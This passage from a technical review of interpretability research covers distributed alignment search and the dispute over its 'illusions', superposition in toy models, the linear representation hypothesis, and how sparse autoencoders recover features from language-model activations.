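Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. With the two equality comparisons as intermediate variables, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-based match closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. The researchers computed these scores on the same data they used to fit the rotation, so the scores may partly reflect overfitting. Later studies such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measure accuracy on swaps held out from the fitting.

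Their second experiment shows why a perfect score can be misleading. BERT compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with the variable "the first word entails the second" scored 1.00 in layer 9. But the researchers then found that the subspace for this variable split into two smaller subspaces that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Swapping both identities also swaps the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a computed relation from a pair of stored words. On the equality task, the corresponding check scored about 0.5, which is good evidence that the small network had computed the relation rather than only storing the items being compared.

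With DAS, the unit of explanation is already a direction or subspace instead of a built-in component. Many neurons can contribute to one variable, and several variables can share the same neurons. But researchers must supply the algorithm before the search starts, because training needs the outputs that the algorithm predicts. DAS can therefore locate variables that researchers have proposed, but it can't suggest new ones. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy of choosing the variables first and then locating them "what-then-where".

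### Alpaca and the price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The original DAS needed a separate run for each subspace size. The new version, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation.

The researchers asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. It answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested whether Alpaca was carrying out any of four algorithms. All four solve the task perfectly, so their answers alone could not distinguish them.

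| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

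Each figure is the best result over several layers, token positions and training runs, so all four are somewhat optimistic. Even so, the two boundary algorithms did much better than the others. The left-boundary algorithm also checks the upper limit but has no separate variable for the result, so its slightly higher score doesn't mean that Alpaca ignores that limit.

Reusing a learned rotation under new conditions gave stronger evidence. A rotation fitted with the range $5.49–8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 with the range $2.51–5.51. For the algorithm with two boundaries, accuracy fell only to 0.83, both when the researchers added irrelevant text and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". As a control, they fitted Boundless DAS to a model with the same architecture and random weights. IIA for this model reached up to 69% at some positions, about the same as always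 choosing the most common answer (66%), and fell to zero in the transfer tests.

Together, these results are good evidence that Alpaca represents whether the price is above or below each limit, but they don't explain how it makes those comparisons from the digits. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed search would prove little, since the model might store a variable in a non-linear way or use an algorithm that nobody has proposed.

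### Dormant pathways

A subspace swap can produce the predicted output even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third unit carries the number x to the output. The first also contains x, but it has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

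With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the disconnected and dormant units, gives the same output. The base has a projection of 1/√2 on v and the source 5/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output.

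MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but a 768-dimensional output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on the indirect object task, where Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. They used DAS to find a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, then removed the part of it that could not affect the layer's output. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream. In the table, a drop of 100% means the average logit difference between the names fell to zero.

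| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and after further experiments they concluded that it does carry the position.

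They also connect the problem to fact editing. Patching one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights, the kind ROME makes. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and much of Makelov et al.'s evidence. They argue that DAS failed to find anything in the MLP, because the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers. They also object that the logit difference can halve without a change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

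That example is far from the actual case, where a 46.7% drop in the average logit difference reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. The reply's experiments also show that a component can matter even if it can't switch the answer by itself. DAS accuracy was 0% for each individual head in layer 8, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. The 4.2% figure shows that the MLP direction doesn't determine the answer, but the patch may still have created a misleading partial effect.

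Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction fitted this way can simply produce the source's answer, and its success is not evidence of how the model recalls other facts. DAS has many adjustable parameters, so researchers need to test its results on examples they did not use for fitting.

The reply's main theoretical argument is that a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next layer. In the three-unit network, Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part from the third unit's direction reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test for illusions would reject the correct direction. But they don't rescale the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires.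 With rescaling, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same procedure, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles, but they argue that it is meaningful in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

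*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless and harmful departures from natural hidden states, which helps make the disagreement more precise. Both swaps in the example create hidden states that no input produces. The state (1, 0, 5) is harmless because it differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which the output ignores. The state (3, 2, 1) is harmful because it activates the dormant unit. To make harmful departures less likely, the paper proposes adding a penalty to the search to keep altered activations closer to natural ones.

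### Non-linear maps

DAS learns a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden states.

The addition example shows why. Suppose a hidden layer only stores x, y and z, and the network never computes x + y separately. A flexible enough map can compute x + y from the stored digits and present the result as the variable S. After a swap, the map back to the network can produce a hidden state that makes the network output the predicted answer. The swaps all succeed, but the map computes the sum that the test attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the indirect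 object task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

Even rotations can exploit random structure in a large enough network. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks in 2023. It could not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score doesn't show that the network carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The Alpaca results, which were obtained with a rotation and transferred to new prompts, thus rest on an assumption about how the model stores information, though the proof doesn't invalidate them.

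One response is to judge a proposed algorithm by how well it predicts new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that it is best to study which computation a network implements together with generalisation and prediction. The control for Alpaca supports this approach, because the matches found in the random model failed every transfer test. It is less clear how well such tests would work against much more flexible maps.

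Another response is to look for structure that doesn't depend on a proposed algorithm. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) note that causal abstraction identifies variables only relative to a hypothesised graph. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, researchers can recover the same set of numbers describing how a model's activations change from layer to layer, whatever coordinates they use. But a unique description isn't necessarily easy to interpret. On the indirect object task, the directions corresponding to these numbers predicted the effects of ablations less accurately than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

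## Superposition: why single neurons were judged the wrong unit

Distributed alignment search looks for variables in directions that combine many neurons. Researchers already had reason to look beyond individual neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

The best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. When Olah and colleagues optimised images to excite it, they got cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a member of Olah's group, rejected the conclusions the group had drawn from neurons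 like the cat and car one, a dispute covered in a later section.

Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. These neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer of 512 neurons represents thousands of features, most of those features can't have a dedicated neuron. The idea that networks spread a concept over many units is much older, and Barez and colleagues trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work. But when Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they knew of no clear demonstration that trained networks store more features than they have dimensions.

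### A network with too few dimensions

They built a network so simple that they knew all of its features in advance. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i, adds a bias b_i and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero.

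The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity is meant to imitate the real world, where most features are rare. Most words in a text, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King. Training minimises the average of

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the importance I_i represents how much feature i would help a real network with its task.

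Without the ReLU, the network gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. The reason is that its loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i·W_j)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Storing another feature reduces the first sum. Once the dimensions run out, however, the new direction must overlap with existing ones, and the second sum, the interference, grows by at least as much as the first one shrinks.

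The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the false reading for feature j is ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j). When the two directions are more than 90° apart, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it. A negative bias removes small positive overlaps too. The ReLU removes much less interference when several features are active at once, so the network benefits from overlapping directions only if features are rarely active.

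Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the networks stored only the five most important, as they would without the ReLU. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first by overlapping the less important ones and eventually by overlapping all of them.

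With two features and one dimension, the network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, as 1 and −1, but then they cancel out when both are active. As the researchers varied sparsity and relative importance, the best solution changed abruptly from one option to another.

### Five features on a plane

The network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

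Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72° apart, and every bias is −0.31. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72°, or about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 144°, or about −0.81. The table shows the network's output when the listed features are active at full strength.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
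|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the bias reduces the correct reading from 1 to 0.69 and cancels the overlap with the neighbours. Trained networks partly make up for the lost strength by changing the vectors' lengths, so the vectors don't lie exactly on the unit circle. In the second row, the neighbours' overlap offsets the bias, so both readings are correct.

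The model fails in the third row, where features 1 and 3 are active. The reading for feature 1 is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The same happens to feature 3. Feature 2 is absent, but it receives 0.31 from each of its neighbours, which leaves a reading of 0.31 after the bias. A better decoder would not help, because W₁ + W₃ equals 0.62 W₂, so the two active features produce exactly the same h as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62.

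This matters more when features often occur together. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, about 10% of inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 84%, and the errors would outweigh the benefit of storing three extra features.

In the toy model, features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite ones. Larger versions of the model also arrange features in regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

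Overlap also makes weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a weight of 0.31 between neighbouring features that are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such interference weights as a central problem for describing a model's circuits in general instead of explaining one output at a time.

### Recovering sparse features

Two dimensions are a severe restriction. In a space with many dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies when a long list of numbers can be recovered from a much shorter one. Recovery is often possible if most of the original numbers are zero. If at most k of n features are active, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to

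k log(n/k).

For a million features with 100 active at a time, k ln(n/k) is about 920, so roughly a thousand dimensions could be enough if we ignore the constant of proportionality.

In the toy model, each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, so the average number active at once (k) grows in proportion to the total number of features (n). The maximum number of features is then proportional to the number of dimensions, and it rises as features become rarer. Reducing the fraction from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit almost sevenfold.

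These results establish what is possible in principle. Finding the exact sparse solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient algorithm works in every case. A network layer can read features only through a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, so it has to approximate that solution. Bricken and colleagues therefore worried that a very powerful recovery method might find features in the activations that the model can't access. This was one reason they used sparse autoencoders (discussed in the next section), which are about as simple as the model's own layers.

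### From the toy model to real neurons

Like a transformer's residual stream, the toy model's hidden space has no neurons or other special coordinates. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to each hidden coordinate as well. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active 5–8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic. At frequencies in between, a single network had both kinds of neuron.

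"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. A network with 40 neurons was trained to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were rare enough, the network learned an approximation that covered more features than it had neurons, and its neurons became polysemantic.

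Real networks resemble the toy model in several ways. They often have both polysemantic neurons and interpretable ones in the same layer. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which fits the theory if later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things. Many neurons in language models seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations and several at weaker ones, as some neurons in the absolute-value network do.

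Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic toy results, so superposition almost certainly occurs in these small networks. The evidence for real networks is much less direct. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check whether they outnumber its dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The amount of superposition also depends on details of the setup. The Redwood researchers got quite different results with other activation functions, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a common training setting that affects the size of the weights, changes how many features the toy model stores.

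### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic for another reason. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

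- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss there. In the other three-quarters of cases it must guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The neuron's activation is the same for A and B, so the model has merged the two features, and no analysis of this neuron could separate them. This differs from superposition, where the features still have different directions that researchers can hope to find.

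Elhage and colleagues had suggested either training models without superposition or recovering the overlapping directions from an ordinary model afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried the first approach, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. This result and the earlier example led them to conclude that the approach would not work for language models, so they turned to recovering the directions. Their argument depends on the loss function that language models use. With squared error, a neuron with one meaning can do at least as well as a polysemantic one.

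A third possibility is that a network has no more features than dimensions but stores them in directions that don't line up with its neurons, as in the rotated two-neuron network in the previous section. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a poor unit of explanation, but its existence doesn't show that the layer contains a larger set of clean features.

### Are features directions?

Recovering features as directions makes sense only if models represent them that way, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two claims: that every feature lies along a single line in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of a small number of these features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version, in which all features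 are directions, from a weak one, in which some are.

The evidence for the weak version is good. In word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to that for "queen". Researchers have also found directions in language models for the truth of a statement and for the latitude and longitude of a place. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such directions, since a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction.

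Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how researchers describe the features. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on the board game Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but Nanda and colleagues later found another description of the same features under which they were directions. Even then, "the direction" of a feature can be ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to 1.

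Engels and colleagues looked for exceptions to the strong version. A two-dimensional feature counts as an exception only if it is more than a pair of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but points on a circle do not, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

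They found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order. To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

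This is strong evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction. It does not contradict the second claim, because a circle lies in a plane and an activation can still be a sum of features that each occupy a few dimensions. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret.

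A circle of seven points does not have to represent a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. When the researchers moved the representation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted time for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the predicted time by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

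Other concepts may be truly continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that many concepts have curved representations, or manifolds, and that moving along them smoothly changes a model's colour names and descriptions of temperature. This suggests that the representations are continuous, but smooth outputs don't prove it. Gupta and colleagues also got fairly smooth changes for weekdays when they intervened near the model's output, but abrupt changes when they intervened early. They have not yet tested naturally continuous concepts such as colour.

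Some curved representations also challenge the second claim. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a model's representations of a distribution's mean and standard deviation combine as two independent parts. Predictions that assumed this independence did not match the model's activations.

A method that looks for single directions can describe a feature that is a curve, but only in pieces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model keeps count to predict line breaks, and describes the same mechanism both as many discrete features and as a few curves. The discrete features made the mechanism easier to discover but harder to understand, because they split it into so many small parts and interactions.

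## Sparse autoencoders: how activations are split into features

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, researchers who want to find them must work out both the direction of each feature and how strongly it is active on a given input, knowing neither in advance. Since 2023 the standard tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. An SAE expands a few dimensions into many units and then compresses them again, which reverses the toy model of superposition, where many features were compressed into a few dimensions. Barez and colleagues note that the method builds on decades of work on sparse coding. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge applied it to a small transformer in 2022.

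### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be a vector of n activations from one part of a model on one token, such as the values of an MLP's 512 neurons. The SAE has m units, usually many more than n. It computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d.

The first line is the encoder. W_e is a matrix with one row of n weights for each unit, and b_e holds one bias per unit. The result f is a list of m numbers, none of them negative, that gives each unit's activation. The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_d is a vector d_i, the direction that belongs to unit i, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the units' activations. The vector b_d is a learned baseline, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The result x′ is the reconstruction:

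x ≈ b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the units' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction.

To see why the penalty makes the solution sparse, take x = (3, 4), a baseline of zero, and three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly by activating the first two units at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. Activating only the third unit at strength 5 also rebuilds x exactly, but the penalty is 5λ, so training favors the single unit. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the network could halve every activation and double every direction,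 which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Researchers call the units SAE features, but at this stage each is only a unit with a direction. The loss doesn't measure meaning or what the language model does with the activations, so later tests must determine whether an SAE feature corresponds to something the model represents and uses.

### Training and dead units

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and a 512-neuron MLP, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Path expansion had been unable to handle this kind of MLP. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens, ran it on 40 million stretches of text, and recorded the MLP neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each. They then shuffled these activation vectors and trained SAEs on 8 billion of them. The SAEs, also called dictionaries,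 had between 512 and 131,072 units, and they studied one with 4,096 units most closely.

A common problem in training is that some units stop responding to any input. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a unit that outputs zero everywhere gets no gradient and can't recover. Bricken and colleagues dealt with these dead units by resampling them at four points early in training:

1. They identified every unit that had not been active in the last 12,500 training steps.
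2. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead unit, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss on that input.
3. They set the unit's decoder direction to the direction of the chosen input. The encoder weights got the same direction but only a fifth of the usual length, so that the revived unit would respond weakly at first.

Dead units therefore restart where the SAE is doing worst. In the 4,096-unit dictionary, 168 units were still dead at the end of training. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, and the researchers considered such units an artefact of training because almost none made sense. They excluded both groups from their analyses, which left 3,636 units.

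They also let the encoder and decoder learn separate weights. The decoder has to reproduce a feature's direction, while the encoder has to distinguish that feature from similar ones. In a replication on another one-layer model, Neel Nanda found that a unit's encoder and decoder weights had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, or an angle of 60°.

### Testing an Arabic script feature

One of the 4,096 units responds to text in Arabic script, which includes Persian and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues checked it in several ways.

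To measure specificity, they scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share rises from 25% when the unit is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations are therefore much less reliable evidence of Arabic text, though they also have less effect on the model's output.

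Sensitivity is whether the unit activates whenever Arabic script is present, and often it doesn't. It doesn't respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, which activates a different unit. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the unit typically responds only to the second, and another unit responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the unit's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74.

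The downstream tests are the most important, because the SAE is trained without information about what the rest of the model does with the activations. If a unit only reflected a pattern in the text, we would have no reason to expect its effects to make sense. In a one-layer model, researchers can calculate a unit's effect on the logits almost exactly by multiplying its direction by the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding. The tokens whose logits the Arabic unit raised most were mainly Arabic characters and pieces of them. Subtracting the unit's contribution from the neurons' activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the unit at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the generated text matched their interpretation of the unit.

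No single neuron responds to Arabic the way this unit does. Among the 20 inputs that activated each neuron most strongly, Arabic appeared only once, for one neuron. The unit's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a very similar unit, with a correlation of 0.91. Across all the units studied, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

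This is strong evidence that the model has an Arabic feature and uses it, but weak evidence about typical units. Bricken and colleagues picked this unit, along with units for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), because a program can easily check whether a text belongs to these categories.

### Ratings and recovered loss

To find out how interpretable the rest were, one author rated samples without knowing whether they came from an SAE feature or a neuron. The samples covered the full range of activations, because the strongest ones alone can hide a neuron's other meanings. Scores went up to 14 and were higher for interpretations that were confident, specific, and consistent with both the activations and the effects on the logits. The median was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis. The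 gap is very large, but it comes from only 162 features and neurons, all rated by the same author.

For larger comparisons, the team had a language model, Claude, describe each unit (an SAE feature or a neuron) from examples of its activations, then use the description to predict the unit's activations on new text. Claude's predictions were better for SAE features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the description to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% of the time for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

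As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's units responded to every occurrence of one particular token, such as "file", which made them very easy to describe. The trained model did better in both the human ratings and the logit test, and the shuffled model scored at chance on the logit test. A good score for predicting activations therefore shows that a unit is easy to describe, but not necessarily that it reflects anything the model has learned.

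The researchers also asked how much of the MLP's work the dictionary captures. They replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the language model's loss:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

A score of 1 means the reconstruction does as well as the original activations, and 0 means it does no better than deleting the MLP's output. The 4,096-unit dictionary scored 0.79, and one with 131,072 units scored 0.945. Bricken and colleagues warned that these scores probably make the reconstructions look better than they are, because a model with its MLP deleted is an especially bad baseline.

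### Feature splitting

The size of the dictionary affects which features appear. Bricken and colleagues found one unit for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 units, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384, a pattern they call feature splitting.

Two of the three units were easy to tell apart because one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. This difference helps predict the next token. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit can't start with another digit, and the digit unit raised the logits of digits much less than the letter unit did. The third unit puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. They would probably not have thought to train a probe for this distinction, so it is a good example of what an unsupervised method can add.

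Other cases of splitting are harder to interpret. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred units that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as physics or machine learning. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of very specific features, many of which point in similar directions, and that a small dictionary merges similar features into coarser ones. If so, the exact size of the dictionary is not critical.

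But the L1 penalty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the model has one feature for "the" and one for physics. An accurate description would need two active units at each "the" in a physics text, but the penalty is lower with a single specialised unit, just as it was with the third unit in the (3, 4) example. Bricken and colleagues think the specific features are at least partly real, because adding the separate effects of "the" and "physics" can't predict the next noun as sharply as a dedicated feature can. They also accept that if some features form continuous families, there may be no correct number of features.

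### The parallel work on Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions at almost the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two multi-layer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The encoder and decoder shared weights. They used at most 50 million activation vectors, and a training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

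To make the comparison more demanding than one with neurons alone, they also tested random directions, principal components, and independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve. Using 150 features from each method, they measured how well a language model's description of a feature predicted its activations. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer they were barely better than the baselines. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one layer's dictionary had correlations of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

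Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether SAE features isolate the information that matters for a task. They ran Pythia-410M on indirect object sentences and patched individual SAE features instead of whole components. If f_i is a feature's activation on the original sentence and g_i its activation on a version with a different name, the patched residual stream is

x + Σ (g_i − f_i) d_i,

where the sum covers only the chosen features. Reaching a given similarity to the model's predictions on the other sentence took fewer patches than with principal components, and the changes to the residual stream were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity itself seems to be responsible. This is one task, though, and sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target even with many patches, because they reconstruct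 the activations less accurately.

The SAEs also lost substantial information elsewhere. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) from 25 to 40. On MLP layers, so many units died that some dictionaries had fewer live units than the layer had neurons.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

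Part of the error comes from the loss function itself. Suppose the true activation of a feature is 1, no other feature is active, and λ is 0.2. The SAE then chooses f to minimise

(1 − f)² + 0.2f.

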